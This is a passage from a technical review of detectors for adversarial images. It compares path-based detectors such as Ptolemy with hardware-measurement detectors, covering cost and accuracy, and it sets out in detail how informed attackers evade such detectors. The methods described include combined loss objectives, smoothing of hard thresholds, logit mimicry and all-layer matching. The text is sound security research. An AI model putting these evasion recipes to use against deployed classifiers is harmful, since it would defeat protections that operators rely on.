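Gan and colleagues also compared Ptolemy with DeepFense, which checks the classifier by running up to 16 additional networks alongside it. On CIFAR-10, even Ptolemy's forward variant scored 0.11 higher on average than the 16-network version of DeepFense. On DenseNet, another image classifier, they report detecting 100% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 96% detection and 3.8% false positives for the best previous method. They do not give the number of test images for this result, so it is unclear how close to zero the actual false positive rate is. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign images could still have an actual rate as high as about 0.3%.

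### What an AUC of 0.94 would mean in use

Attacks may be much rarer than one image in a thousand, the rate in the earlier example. If only 100 images in a million are attacks, a detector with the same 90% true positive rate and 5% false positive rate flags 90 attacks and 49,995 benign images. Fewer than one in 500 flagged images is an attack, and checking them all at one minute each would take a person about 835 hours. For half of the flagged images to be attacks, with 90 attacks still caught, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

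A detector's AUC does not show whether it can catch most attacks with few false alarms. For example, one detector might give 88% of attacks scores that no benign image gets, and be unable to tell the other 12% from benign images. Its AUC would be 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94, and it could catch 88% of attacks with no false alarms.

If another detector has the same AUC of 0.94, and its scores for benign images and for attacks follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, it catches about 71% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, 45% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. At 0.01%, it catches about six attacks and still raises 100 false alarms in the million images. On the same assumption, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.98 to catch 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, as in the example above, so that example is more favourable than most published results. With an AUC of 0.86, the detector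 would catch fewer than half of the attacks at that rate.

The real score distributions probably lie between these two cases. On LeNet, almost all normal images scored 1, which is closer to the first case. On larger networks, the scores of normal and adversarial images overlap more, and an average AUC doesn't determine the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

More recent work reports results in ways that are easier to apply. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) sets each detector's threshold using only clean images, which fixes the false positive rate before any attack appears. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. This is much more informative than an AUC, although a 1% rate would still produce about 10,000 false alarms in a million clean images.

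How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after the detector flags an image. If a car can take another picture, a false alarm delays it by a fraction of a second, and even a 5% false alarm rate may be tolerable. That rate is likely to be far too high if a service rejects the image or sends it to a person for review.

### Why extraction is expensive

Qiu and colleagues timed the extraction of a single path in seconds.

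| Network | Gates of Wang and colleagues | Effective path, all layers | Effective path, last layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 106.4 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 406.3 | 68.32 | 0.83 |

The gates are slow because each image needs its own 30-step search. At 106 seconds per image, each step takes more than three seconds on a small network. This suggests an inefficient implementation, so the exact ratio between the methods' running times is doubtful. But 30 forward and backward passes will always take much longer than the single forward pass that classifies the image.

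Tracing contributions avoids the search but requires extra memory and sorting. An accelerator, a chip designed for neural networks, normally keeps only a running total of the partial sums. Backward extraction needs the individual partial sums after the network has finished, and storing them all would take between 9 and 420 times as much memory, according to Gan and colleagues. The detector then sorts them, but only for the inputs of important neurons, so extraction adds a modest amount of computation, up to 30% on AlexNet at θ = 0.9. It adds far more to the running time, because an accelerator can do thousands of multiplications at once but sorting is much harder to split up. Written purely in software, the basic algorithm added 15.4 times the time of an ordinary run of the network on one image for AlexNet, and 50.7 times for ResNet50.

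Gan and colleagues therefore designed additions to an accelerator, along with a compiler that schedules the work. They measured the four variants of Ptolemy relative to inference alone, so 1.0× means no overhead.

| Variant | AlexNet latency | AlexNet energy | ResNet18 latency | ResNet18 energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, cumulative thresholds | 12.3× | 7.7× | 195.4× | 105.9× |
| Backward, hybrid thresholds | 1.7× | 1.4× | 47.3× | 36.1× |
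| Backward, absolute thresholds | 1.2× | 1.1× | 3.2× | 2.0× |
| Forward, absolute thresholds | 1.02× | 1.16× | 2.1× | – |

The abstract of their paper reports an overhead as low as 2%, which is the figure for the forward variant on AlexNet, where it is the least accurate of the four variants. On ResNet18, the same variant roughly doubles the running time. If a classifier took 10 milliseconds per image, the forward variant would raise that to 10.2 milliseconds on AlexNet and 21 on ResNet18. The most accurate variant would raise it to 123 milliseconds on AlexNet and almost two seconds on ResNet18, which is too slow for a car's camera.

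Gan and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to depth. ResNet18 has 18 layers to AlexNet's eight, and a larger proportion of its neurons are important, so there is more to extract. This suggests that larger networks, most of which are deeper still, would require even more extraction.

The special hardware seems to do little to speed up the most accurate variant. On AlexNet, this variant's latency is 12.3 times that of inference with the hardware and 15.4 times in software, although the two figures may not use the same settings. Most of the saving comes from changing the extraction rule. Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the latency to 4.7 times that of inference but also lowers the AUC. Raising θ to 0.9 lowers the AUC too, and increases the latency to 25.7 times that of inference.

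### Overlapping, recomputing and skipping work

The forward variant is fast mainly because of pipelining, which means that extraction overlaps with inference. The timelines in Gan and colleagues' slides show forward extraction running one layer behind inference, whereas backward extraction adds all of its work at the end.

Suppose a network has eight layers that take 1 millisecond each to compute, and extracting the path takes half a millisecond per layer. Running inference and then extraction takes 12 milliseconds. Pipelining them takes 8.5 milliseconds, because only the last layer's extraction remains when inference ends. Pipelining hides most of the extraction time only if extraction is faster than inference. If extraction took 2 milliseconds per layer, the pipelined total would be 17 milliseconds, more than twice the time for inference alone. Something similar probably happens on ResNet18,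 where Gan and colleagues found that extraction took too long to hide.

Pipelining saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of work, so detection still uses extra energy. On AlexNet, the forward variant takes only 2% more time than inference alone but uses 16% more energy. The compiler also pipelines within a layer for the cumulative rule, where the hardware can sort one neuron's partial sums while it adds up those of the previous neuron.

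Extraction uses fewer than 5% of the partial sums, so to save memory Ptolemy discards them all during inference and recomputes the ones it needs after identifying the important neurons. This takes 12.8 MB of additional memory for AlexNet, 17.6 MB for ResNet18 and 148 MB for the much larger VGG19. With absolute thresholds, the hardware can compare each partial sum with the threshold as soon as it is computed and store a single bit, which reduces the additional memory to 1.6 MB for AlexNet and 18.5 MB for VGG19.

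The added hardware makes the accelerator 5.2% larger. On-chip memory accounts for 3.9 percentage points of this, and the units that multiply and add account for 0.4. Gan and colleagues obtained these figures from a detailed circuit design and a simulator, not from a manufactured chip. Their baseline was small, a grid of 20 by 20 multiplying units. When they enlarged the grid to 32 by 32, the additional area rose to 6.4% and the forward variant's delay on AlexNet rose from 2.1% to 4.4%. The delay grew because a larger grid speeds up inference, leaving less time to run extraction alongside it. Data-centre accelerators have many more units, so the path-extraction hardware would have to grow with them to keep the delay low.

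The simplest way to reduce overhead, reading only the last few layers, may also be the most effective. On AlexNet, backward extraction with cumulative thresholds took 1.1 times as long as inference and used 1.1 times the energy when it stopped after three layers, with virtually no loss of accuracy. Its delay is about 10%, compared with 2% for the forward variant, but its AUC is 0.03 higher, which looks like the better trade-off for most uses.

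Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their AUCs on AlexNet stopped improving after three layers for every type of input except random images, which needed four. On ResNet-50, extracting ten of the 50 layers was enough and took less than a second instead of 68 seconds. Gan and colleagues say that ResNet18 behaves similarly but give no figures, so it is unclear how much early stopping would reduce ResNet18's 195.4-fold latency. For forward extraction, starting at a later layer saves no time because pipelining already hides the extraction time, but it reduces energy use by 8.4%.

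### A recent detector built on graphs

Of the recent detectors, NeuroTrace is the most similar to the original path detectors. For each input, it builds a graph whose nodes are the channels or neurons with activations above a threshold, and whose edges are the connections between them, labelled with their weights. Like Ptolemy's forward extraction, it selects by size of activation. But it has no class paths, and instead uses a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input and learns from examples to separate benign graphs from adversarial ones.

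Ben Hmida and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-20 that classifies CIFAR-10 images, using six attacks. When they trained and tested the detector on the same attack, accuracy was above 96% and AUC above 0.96 for every attack, with most AUCs close to 1. They also trained one detector on a mixture of attacks. They trained others on attacks that use the model's internals and tested them on attacks that only query the model, and vice versa. They report that the signal transfers well. The method also worked on two networks that recognize malicious software, so it is not limited to images.

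The attacks on images were unusually strong, though. Ben Hmida and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as a stress test. If the pattern in Qiu and colleagues' results holds, subtler attacks would be harder to detect. Each test set also contained only 200 benign images. A false positive rate of 1% is two images, so the test cannot measure the much lower rates that a service with few attacks would need.

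Extracting a graph takes about 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Each graph takes up 0.5 to 2 MB, so keeping the graphs of a million images for later inspection would require 0.5 to 2 terabytes. The method in *Provable Adversarial Detection* also needs only one pass through the network and takes 120 milliseconds per image. The paper reports that some rival methods need much more memory because they process several transformed copies of each image. These timings come from different machines and networks, so they show only roughly how fast current detectors run. Neither method needs a specially designed chip.

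### Detecting attacks from hardware measurements

An attack that changes which neurons are active may also change how much power the processor uses or how it accesses memory. A detector could therefore measure the hardware without reading the network's activations. This would add little overhead, and it would suit people who run a licensed model they cannot inspect. Published results range from nearly perfect detection to none.

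The most impressive results come from *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), which measured the power consumption of two microcontrollers, the small processors found in household devices, while they ran three small networks. AdvScan records power traces for known benign inputs and applies a t-test, a standard test of whether a measurement differs from an expected average. It flags an input if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Across 318,400 inputs, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. The miss rate implies that roughly 250,000 of the inputs were adversarial and about 70,000 were benign. If the benign inputs were independent, the true false alarm rate is probably below 0.005%, which is far better than any path detector has shown.

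It is also surprising given Paul and Zuzak's preliminary experiment. They compared the power trace of one benign image with that of an adversarial image that received the same label, and noise made the two almost indistinguishable. A clear difference appeared only after they averaged 150 traces of each kind. They point out that an attacker typically submits an altered input only once, so a detector can't rely on averaging. An independent replication would be valuable, especially on a larger processor that runs other programs at the same time.

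In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* (2026), Bouhlal and Brust tried using hardware measurements to help detect altered images. Their network marks which pixels of a satellite image belong to a ship. They ran it on the Jetson Orin, a small computer for drones and robots, and collected three sets of features for each image. The image features include texture, fine detail and how much the picture changes under JPEG compression. The profiling features cover the network's output map and the time each operation takes. The hardware features are readings of power, temperature, memory and processor load, taken every 10 milliseconds. For each type of alteration, they trained a classifier on 14,000 images and tested it on 6,000, half of them clean.

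| Alteration | AUC, image features | AUC, profiling features | AUC, hardware features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Repeated gradient attack | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Black and white specks, heavy | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Black and white specks, light | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Blur | 1.00 | 0.53–0.57 | 0.48–0.50 |
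| Inverted brightness | 1.00 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.49 |

Detection from the hardware readings was no better than guessing. Bouhlal and Brust suggest that this is because the monitoring tool measures the whole computer, including background programs, so the effect of an altered image is too small to stand out. That would also explain the contrast with AdvScan, where the processor did little besides run the network.

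Nearly all the detection came from image features. These already scored 1.00, so the test could not show an improvement from adding profiling features, although Bouhlal and Brust conclude that profiling features offer complementary signals for some attacks. The most useful profiling features were statistics of the output map, such as its average and maximum, and timings contributed less. No profiling feature recorded which neurons were important, so the study is not a direct test of paths. Only two of the alterations were attacks computed from the network's gradients. The rest were noise, blur and inversion, which change a picture's statistics in obvious ways.

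The early work on paths by Wang, Qiu, Gan and their colleagues compared their detectors with one another and with other methods that run neural networks, but not with simple image statistics. If a check on texture and fine detail catches the same attacks, there is little reason to spend computation on extracting paths. Paths may have an advantage on subtler attacks. Bouhlal and Brust, reviewing earlier work, describe a detector based on an image's frequency content that did well on gradient attacks but worse on DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Ptolemy's AUC on the Carlini and Wagner attack was 0.95. Testing whether paths do better would require a direct comparison on the same images.

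Even the image features would produce many false alarms in a service where attacks are rare. Against the fast gradient sign method, their AUC rounds to 1, but they wrongly flagged 14 of 3,000 clean images. At that rate, a million clean images would produce about 4,700 false alarms.

Results from other hardware studies vary just as much. According to Bouhlal and Brust, a 2020 study found no reliable sign of attacks in a processor's performance counters, which tally events such as memory accesses. AdvHunter, a 2024 detector, had a reported accuracy of up to 99.25% using counts of cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. Monitoring a graphics processor gave 80 to 90% accuracy for some attacks on handwritten digits, but only 65 to 70% on more complex pictures. A 2025 design used counters built into the accelerator to record quantities such as the share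 of activations equal to zero, and detected DeepFool attacks with up to 98% accuracy. This design is the closest to path detection because its counters summarize only the network's own activity.

Similar measurements can reveal other kinds of tampering. *BARE-AI* (2026) uses counters of this type to detect bit-flip attacks, which alter the network's stored weights rather than its input, and then to find and repair the damaged layers. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) reports high accuracy against several kinds of attack, using physical measurements taken during inference. An altered weight can affect every input the network processes, which gives a detector many chances to detect it, whereas an adversarial example may pass through only once.

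## Can an attacker who knows the profile make an input that fits it?

An attacker who has a detector's stored class paths can search for an image that the network mislabels and whose path also fits the profile for the wrong label. Attackers with this much knowledge have defeated many detectors that read a network's internal activations. Nobody seems to have published an independent attack on Ptolemy, though a little-known one may exist. Ptolemy's inventors tested their own attack, but they gave the attacker a harder task than evading the detector.

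### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

An ordinary attack lowers a loss, L, which is small when the network assigns the class t that the attacker wants. To evade a detector as well, the attacker adds the detector's suspicion score, D, and looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

L(x′, t) + λ·D(x′), where no pixel of x′ differs from the original image x by more than ε.

The constant λ sets how much weight evasion gets. For a path detector, D could be 1 − S, where S is the path similarity. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, then brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit.

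Carlini and Wagner used a version that looks for the smallest successful change instead of fixing a limit. When the detector was a neural network, they merged it with the classifier into one network with an extra class, "adversarial". The extra class scores (d + 1)·Z, where Z is the highest score the classifier gives any ordinary class and d is the detector's output, which is positive for suspect images. If Z is 10, a detector output of 0.2 gives the extra class a score of 12, so it wins, while an output of −0.3 gives it 7, so it loses. An image that makes the merged network output "gibbon" has therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector, and the attacker can find such an image with any method that works on an ordinary classifier.

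The weighted sum can fail to find a suitable image even when one exists. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes a common failure called perturbation waste. The search keeps lowering the detector's score long after the image would pass, and uses up the permitted change without altering the label. A different λ might prevent this, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance, and it may change during the search.

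Their simpler remedy is to work on one goal at a time. While the network does not yet output t, each step works on the label, and once it does, each step works on the detector. A second version also stops a step towards one goal from undoing progress on the other. If u is the direction that helps the current goal and v the direction that helps the other, the attacker moves along

u − (u·v / v·v)·v,

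which is u without the part that lies along v. In an image of just two pixels, u might be (3, 1) and v might be (−1, 1). A step along u would set the other goal back, because u·v is −2. The corrected step is (2, 2), which still helps the current goal and, if the step is small, leaves the other unaffected.

### Getting past hard thresholds

These searches need a score that changes slightly when a pixel changes slightly, but path similarity does not change this way. Suppose the detector counts every neuron with a partial sum above φ = 0.2 as important, and a neuron outside the gibbon path has a partial sum of 0.22. The attacker wants to remove this neuron from the input's path. Lowering its partial sum to 0.21 is progress, but its bit is still 1, so the score stays the same. The gradient is zero, so the search can't use it to choose how to change the pixels.

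The standard solution is to replace the step with a smooth curve during the search, for example

1 / (1 + e^(−(s − φ)/τ)),

where s is the partial sum and τ controls how gradual the curve is. With τ at 0.02, the neuron's bit becomes 0.73 when s is 0.22 and 0.62 when s is 0.21, so the search can tell that the change helped. The attacker then checks the finished image against the real detector.

The cumulative rule is harder to attack with gradients, because whether it selects a neuron depends on how the neuron's partial sum ranks among the others. An attacker could work around this by extracting the current path as the detector does, listing the important neurons outside the class path, taking a step that lowers their partial sums, and repeating. The list stays fixed during each step, so the gradient exists.

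Ptolemy's random forest has no useful gradient either, but the attacker doesn't need one. The forest receives only the path similarity, so it should pass an image whose similarity is typical of benign images. If 95% of benign gibbon pictures score at least 0.9, an image that scores slightly above 0.9 will usually pass, even with nearly a tenth of its important neurons outside the gibbon path.

Bryniarski and colleagues overcame a comparable obstacle in a detector based on steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. The detector rounds the differences between neighbouring pixels and counts how often each pair of values occurs. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced each count of 1 with the difference divided by its rounded value, so a difference of 2 contributes 2/2. This leaves the totals unchanged for whole numbers but makes them respond to small changes in a pixel. With no pixel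 changing by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, 98.8% of their attacks succeeded at a false positive rate of 5%. No attack in the original evaluation had succeeded even 3% of the time. Because Bryniarski and colleagues also replaced the original final classifier with a small neural network, their result is mainly evidence that the rounding gave little protection.

### Ptolemy's own adaptive test

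Gan and colleagues recognised that ranking and thresholds block gradients, so they tried several substitutes. The most effective was to make the altered image reproduce the activations of a real image from another class, since two images with all the same activations must also have the same path.

The attack starts from an image x and picks a random training image, xₜ, from a different class. It then looks for the change δ that minimises

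Σᵢ ‖zᵢ(x + δ) − zᵢ(xₜ)‖²,

where zᵢ stands for the list of activations in layer i. The formula squares the difference for each neuron and adds up the results over the layers that the attacker has chosen to match. It needs no separate term for the label, because an image that matches xₜ in the last layer gets the same label as xₜ. Gan and colleagues minimised this loss by projected gradient descent and put no limit on how far the pixels could change. They repeated the attack with five training images from five different classes and kept the result with the lowest loss.

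On AlexNet, the weakest version of the attack matched only the last layer and the strongest matched all eight. Every altered image fooled the classifier. Ptolemy still detected the attacks, but less accurately as they matched more layers. Attacks that matched only three layers were easier to detect than the five ordinary attacks, and those that matched more were harder. The mean squared difference between the altered and original pixels averaged 0.007 and reached at most 0.035.

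Gan and colleagues also found that detection became slightly less accurate as the change to the image grew. Accuracy depended little on how similar the class paths of the original and target classes were, which they took as a sign that an attacker gains little by targeting a class with a similar path. They concluded that Ptolemy defends effectively against adaptive attacks.

### A harder task than evading the detector

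Matching every activation is enough to reproduce a path, as Gan and colleagues acknowledge, but it is far more than an attacker needs to do. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons, of which 40 belong to the gibbon path, and the chosen gibbon picture uses ten of those 40. In the test, the attacker had to reproduce all 200 activations. To get a perfect score from the detector, the attacker only has to ensure that every neuron that becomes important is among the 40. The other 160 can be active, as long as they don't contribute enough to count as important. The attacker can also combine neurons that entered the class path from different gibbon pictures.

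Matching the activations of a single picture is especially restrictive in the early layers, where activations depend so closely on the pixels that reproducing them all nearly reproduces the picture. An attack on all eight layers therefore has to either leave large mismatches or turn the panda into a particular gibbon photograph. Gan and colleagues confirmed that detection accuracy falls to zero once the change is large enough to turn the image into one of another class, but such an image is no longer an adversarial example.

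Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, give another reason why a single guide picture is a poor choice. They measured how far each photograph of a ship was from each photograph of a horse in different layers of a ResNet-50. Pairs that were close in layer 2 were usually also close in layer 5 (rank correlation 0.77), but the correlation between layers 2 and 14 was only 0.16. A picture that is easy to imitate in one layer may therefore be hard to imitate in another. Five guide pictures are not many to choose from, although the problem may be milder in AlexNet, which has fewer layers.

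The loss may also emphasize the wrong neurons. It weights all layers equally, so those with many neurons or large activations dominate the total, whether or not they affect the path. It also treats a given difference as equally important in every neuron. In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, Xu, Tao and Zhang found that one fixed limit on activation values hardly works and produces very noisy images, because the same change in activation has a different visible effect in different neurons. They therefore derived a separate limit for each neuron from the distribution of its values. This result is only an analogy for Ptolemy's test, because their limits applied to a benign input's own activations, whereas Ptolemy's test copied those of another image.

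Gan and colleagues assume an attacker who includes path similarity in the loss, but the loss in the attack they ran contains only activations. They also used this loss to choose among the five candidates. An informed attacker would choose by the detector's own score and keep going until a candidate passed. They say they tried other substitutes for path similarity, so they may have tested a closer one and found it less effective. Without details of those attempts, we can't tell whether path similarity is hard to optimise or the attempts were poor.

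The reported changes to the images don't settle the matter either. Gan and colleagues do not state the scale of their pixel values. If it runs from 0 to 1, a mean squared difference of 0.007 corresponds to a root mean square change of about 21 brightness levels out of 255, and the maximum of 0.035 to about 48 levels. On a scale from −1 to 1, the brightness changes would be half as large. Many attacks in this field change no pixel by more than 8 levels, which keeps the mean squared difference below 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1. So it looks as though this attack altered the images much more than usual and Ptolemy still detected many of them. Ptolemy may force attackers to make large changes, or the attack may have mainly changed activations that don't affect detection. The test cannot distinguish these explanations.

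Gan and colleagues follow a published guideline to measure attacks that have no limit on the change to the input by how much change they need, because such attacks should always succeed. But their 100% success rate is only for fooling the classifier. They do not report the smallest change that both fools the classifier and evades the detector, which would be the informative figure.

Their graph probably understates how much detection depends on the size of the change. Each point averages over all attacks up to a given size, so the many small changes outweigh the few large ones. If the detector caught 90% of 90 attacks with small changes and 50% of ten attacks with large ones, the curve would fall only from 90% to 86%. They plotted the effect of class similarity in the same way.

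Gan and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that a strict requirement on the path would leave no gradient to follow, and that trying every possible change would take far too long because a 200 by 200 pixel colour picture has 120,000 values, each with 256 levels. They tried a limited exhaustive search, but the pictures it produced no longer resembled the originals. For future work, they suggest heuristics such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

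This is a reasonable argument against exhaustive search, but it doesn't justify matching every activation. An attacker could replace the hard thresholds with a smooth curve like the one above and optimise path similarity directly. Gan and colleagues released the trained weights, the class paths and the code for the adaptive attacks on AlexNet, so this would be easy to set up.

### Informed attacks on detectors that read activations

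Independent researchers have attacked several detectors that partly resemble Ptolemy. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers and evaded every one when they knew its parameters. Five did not increase robustness, three made attacks slightly harder, and two helped appreciably only on simple datasets. Some of the ten use only pixel values or changes in the output, so their failure is weak evidence about detectors that use activation paths.

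One of the detectors passes activations from inside a ResNet to a small detection network. In Carlini and Wagner's reconstruction, it caught 99% of simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against a stronger attack that ignored the detector, it caught 81% but also flagged 28% of benign images. Their merged-network attack defeated it completely. The average change to the image, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values, rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

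Another detector, more similar to class paths, measures how near an image's activations in the last hidden layer lie to those of training images with the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against attackers who didn't know about it, because 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical of their predicted class than the original images did. It worked on handwritten digits, so Carlini and Wagner attacked it there. They first fooled the classifier, then adjusted the image until it scored as well as the median training image. The attack evaded the detector, but it nearly doubled the average change to the image, from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice. A profile of typical activations can therefore force attackers to make larger changes, at least on simple images.

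A defence that survives one informed attack may still be weak, as Carlini and Wagner found with a third detector. This detector runs the network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and flags images for which the predictions vary. When they attacked it with the merged-network method, it still caught 60% of their images. They realised that the detector's score varied over too wide a range for their search to handle, so they sampled several fixed versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and searched for an image that all of them would mislabel. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Ptolemy has been tested against an attack similar to the first of these, but not against the second.

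The most relevant detector that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked uses the activations of dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Sperl (2023) describes this detector in *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis*. The detector passes the activations to a second network, called an alarm model, which has learned to separate benign inputs from adversarial ones. Like path detectors, it borrows from software testing, in this case the idea of neuron coverage, which tracks the neurons that a set of test inputs activates.

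In the original evaluation, attacks on this detector succeeded at most 13% of the time. With the same limit on pixel changes, 0.01, and a false positive rate of 5%, Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded 83% of the time by working on one goal at a time. Their orthogonal version succeeded only 37% of the time, although it was the better method against some other detectors. With a limit of 0.031, or 8 brightness levels, both versions succeeded every time. Even when the defender rejected half of all benign images, the better attack succeeded 86.5% of the time. The detector's inventors confirmed that the altered images passed the detector.

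This result is more relevant to Ptolemy than most because AlexNet's last three layers are dense, and Ptolemy gets nearly all its accuracy on AlexNet from those layers alone. An attacker who can control dense-layer activations closely enough to avoid triggering a trained alarm model should also be able to control which of them are important. The main difference is that the alarm model had exact gradients, while an attack on path similarity would have to use approximate ones.

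### Copying a profile, and retraining against the copies

A class path is a profile built from benign images, so the most natural attack is to make an input that matches the profile. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) does this to a detector that uses logits, the scores for each class before the network converts them to probabilities. The detector adds random noise to the image and measures how the logits change. Noise tends to undo part of an ordinary attack, which raises the true class's score. The detector's inventors reported a true positive rate of 99% at a false positive rate of 1% on CIFAR-10.

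They had considered an informed attacker, who would most obviously look for a change that keeps the wrong label even when noise is present. Hosseini and colleagues tried this attack. At one noise level, the detector still caught 48.8% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and a stronger version built around a small neural network caught 93.5%. These results cover only one kind of attack, so they don't establish that the detector withstands informed attackers in general.

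Hosseini and colleagues then devised an attack that they call logit mimicry. For each class, they recorded the average logits of benign images, h, and the average logits of the same images with noise, h′. To make an image pass as a member of class t, they minimised

α·‖f(x) − hₜ‖ + (1 − α)·‖f(x + noise) − h′ₜ‖,

where f gives the logits of an image and α is 0.25. No pixel changed by more than 8 levels, and more than 99% of the images fooled the classifier. At a false positive rate of 5%, the original detector caught at most 2.2% of them and the stronger version at most 1.6%. The altered images therefore set off fewer alarms than real ones. This makes sense, because the attack aims for the average of the class, and few real images are so typical.

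Hosseini and colleagues tried the obvious defense of training the detector on the new attack, and detection of mimicry images rose to 62.7% at the same false positive rate. They then added the retrained detector's score to the attacker's loss, and detection fell to 1.7%. Next, they alternated attack and retraining for 25 rounds, using 1,000 new adversarial images and 1,000 benign ones in each. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images but only 2.9% of images designed to evade it.

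Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. This is a broad claim to base on a small detector and one network, and a larger detector with more training data might have resisted the attacks for longer. But the experiment does show that a detector's high score against one round of attack doesn't reliably predict its score against the next.

Retraining would probably help Ptolemy even less, because it can only change which values of path similarity the random forest flags. If attacks and most benign images both score 0.95, no rule based on that number can separate them. The detector of Qiu and colleagues measures each layer's similarity to two class paths, so it has more information to use and an attacker has more numbers to get right.

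The analogy with mimicry is otherwise limited. The mimicry attack had to control 20 numbers, the ten CIFAR-10 logits with and without noise. These all come from the end of the network, where an attacker has the most direct control, whereas a path runs through every layer that the detector reads.

### Fitting every layer at once

Kaya and colleagues tested whether an attacker can make an image look normal throughout a network. They designed their attack for detectors that judge a whole batch of images, and it alters the whole batch together. It minimises

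γ·Σᵢ MMDᵢ(G, X′) + Σⱼ L(x′ⱼ, tⱼ),

where X′ is the batch of altered images, x′ⱼ is one of them and tⱼ is the wrong class that the attacker wants for it. G is a set of benign images that the network assigns to the target classes. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures the difference between two sets of activations in layer i, and is close to zero if the two sets look like samples from the same source. The altered images must resemble the benign ones as a group, but no altered image has to copy a particular benign one. An image can even resemble different benign images in different layers.

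Matching the profile at one layer was not enough to evade detection at another. When Kaya and colleagues attacked the fifth layer of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a statistical test on batches of 100 images detected the attack only 3% of the time at that layer, but every time at the 14th. This supports reading several layers and is consistent with Gan and colleagues' finding that attacks on a few layers of AlexNet were easy to detect.

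They then attacked all the layers. With pixel changes of up to 0.03, or about 8 levels, 97% of the images fooled the classifier, and the test detected the batches at most 3% of the time in any layer. The setting γ controls the trade-off between evading detection and fooling the classifier. Raising it from 32 to 128 lowered another batch detector's detection rate from 6% to 0.3%, but only 58% of the images still fooled the classifier. The attack took ten minutes for 1,000 images on an ordinary graphics processor.

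Some differences remained. That second detector identified the attack 78% of the time when given 2,000 altered images, half of them for tuning. A detector that judges one image at a time cannot collect evidence across many images.

Kaya and colleagues also tested the same altered images against four detectors that judge one image at a time. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of attacks, then measured the share of benign images it flagged. A detector that guesses at random would flag 95% of the benign images.

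| Detector | What it reads | Benign images flagged, ordinary attack | Benign images flagged, all-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Last hidden layer | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | Last hidden layer | 34% | 92% |
| Odds | Logits, with and without noise | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | All layers | 83% | 90% |

Carlini and Wagner attacked Density on handwritten digits, and Hosseini and colleagues attacked Odds with mimicry. Kaya and colleagues did not tailor their attack to any of the four detectors, yet all four performed close to chance, which suggests that they depend on the same difference between benign and adversarial activations.

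JTLA is the most similar to a path detector, because it compares an image with benign examples in every layer and combines the results. It is also the least informative case, because it already did badly against the ordinary attack in the table, so the all-layer attack could not make it much worse. JTLA did work well against another ordinary attack.

### How far the results apply to paths

An attacker can use the same method against path detectors, since any score can go into the combined objective, or a smooth approximation if the score has no gradient. But none of these independent attacks tried to control which neurons are important, so their success rates don't apply to path detectors, and they don't show how much an attacker would have to change an image to evade Ptolemy.

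Path similarity may be harder for an attacker to control than these other scores. Ptolemy's profile refers to individual neurons at fixed positions, while Kaya and colleagues matched much coarser statistics. Those statistics averaged activations over areas of the image, so an image could pass with the right features in slightly different places. Changing one pixel can also alter many partial sums, and removing one neuron from a path may bring in others.

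Other properties make the attacker's job easier. The attacker only has to raise one number, the path similarity, to a normal level. The class path also records only which neurons are important, not how active they are, while the alarm model that Bryniarski and colleagues defeated could use the exact values. The size of ImageNet is also unlikely to protect Ptolemy. Kaya and colleagues' attack worked at least as well on 200 classes of somewhat larger pictures as on CIFAR-10, and they note that models tend to be more sensitive to small changes on more complex tasks.

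To evade Qiu and colleagues' detector, an altered panda image classified as a gibbon, with "panda" as the runner-up class, would have to fit the gibbon path without also fitting the panda path too well. The attacker could penalize similarity to the runner-up's path in the objective, or push "panda" out of second place.

An attacker who wanted exact gradients for the gates of Wang and colleagues would have to trace each pixel's effect through all 30 steps of the search. Recomputing the gates alone during a 200-step attack would take about six hours at the 106 seconds per AlexNet image that Qiu and colleagues measured. That would deter someone who needs thousands of adversarial images, but not someone who needs only one. A faster implementation, or an approximation of the gates that needs less computation, would cut the time.

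## How could an attacker learn the profile, and does hiding it help?

To fit an image to a class path, an attacker needs the network's weights, the extraction rule, the class paths and some idea of which scores the final classifier accepts. An operator could try to keep any of these secret, but some are much harder to hide because an attacker can compute them from the others.

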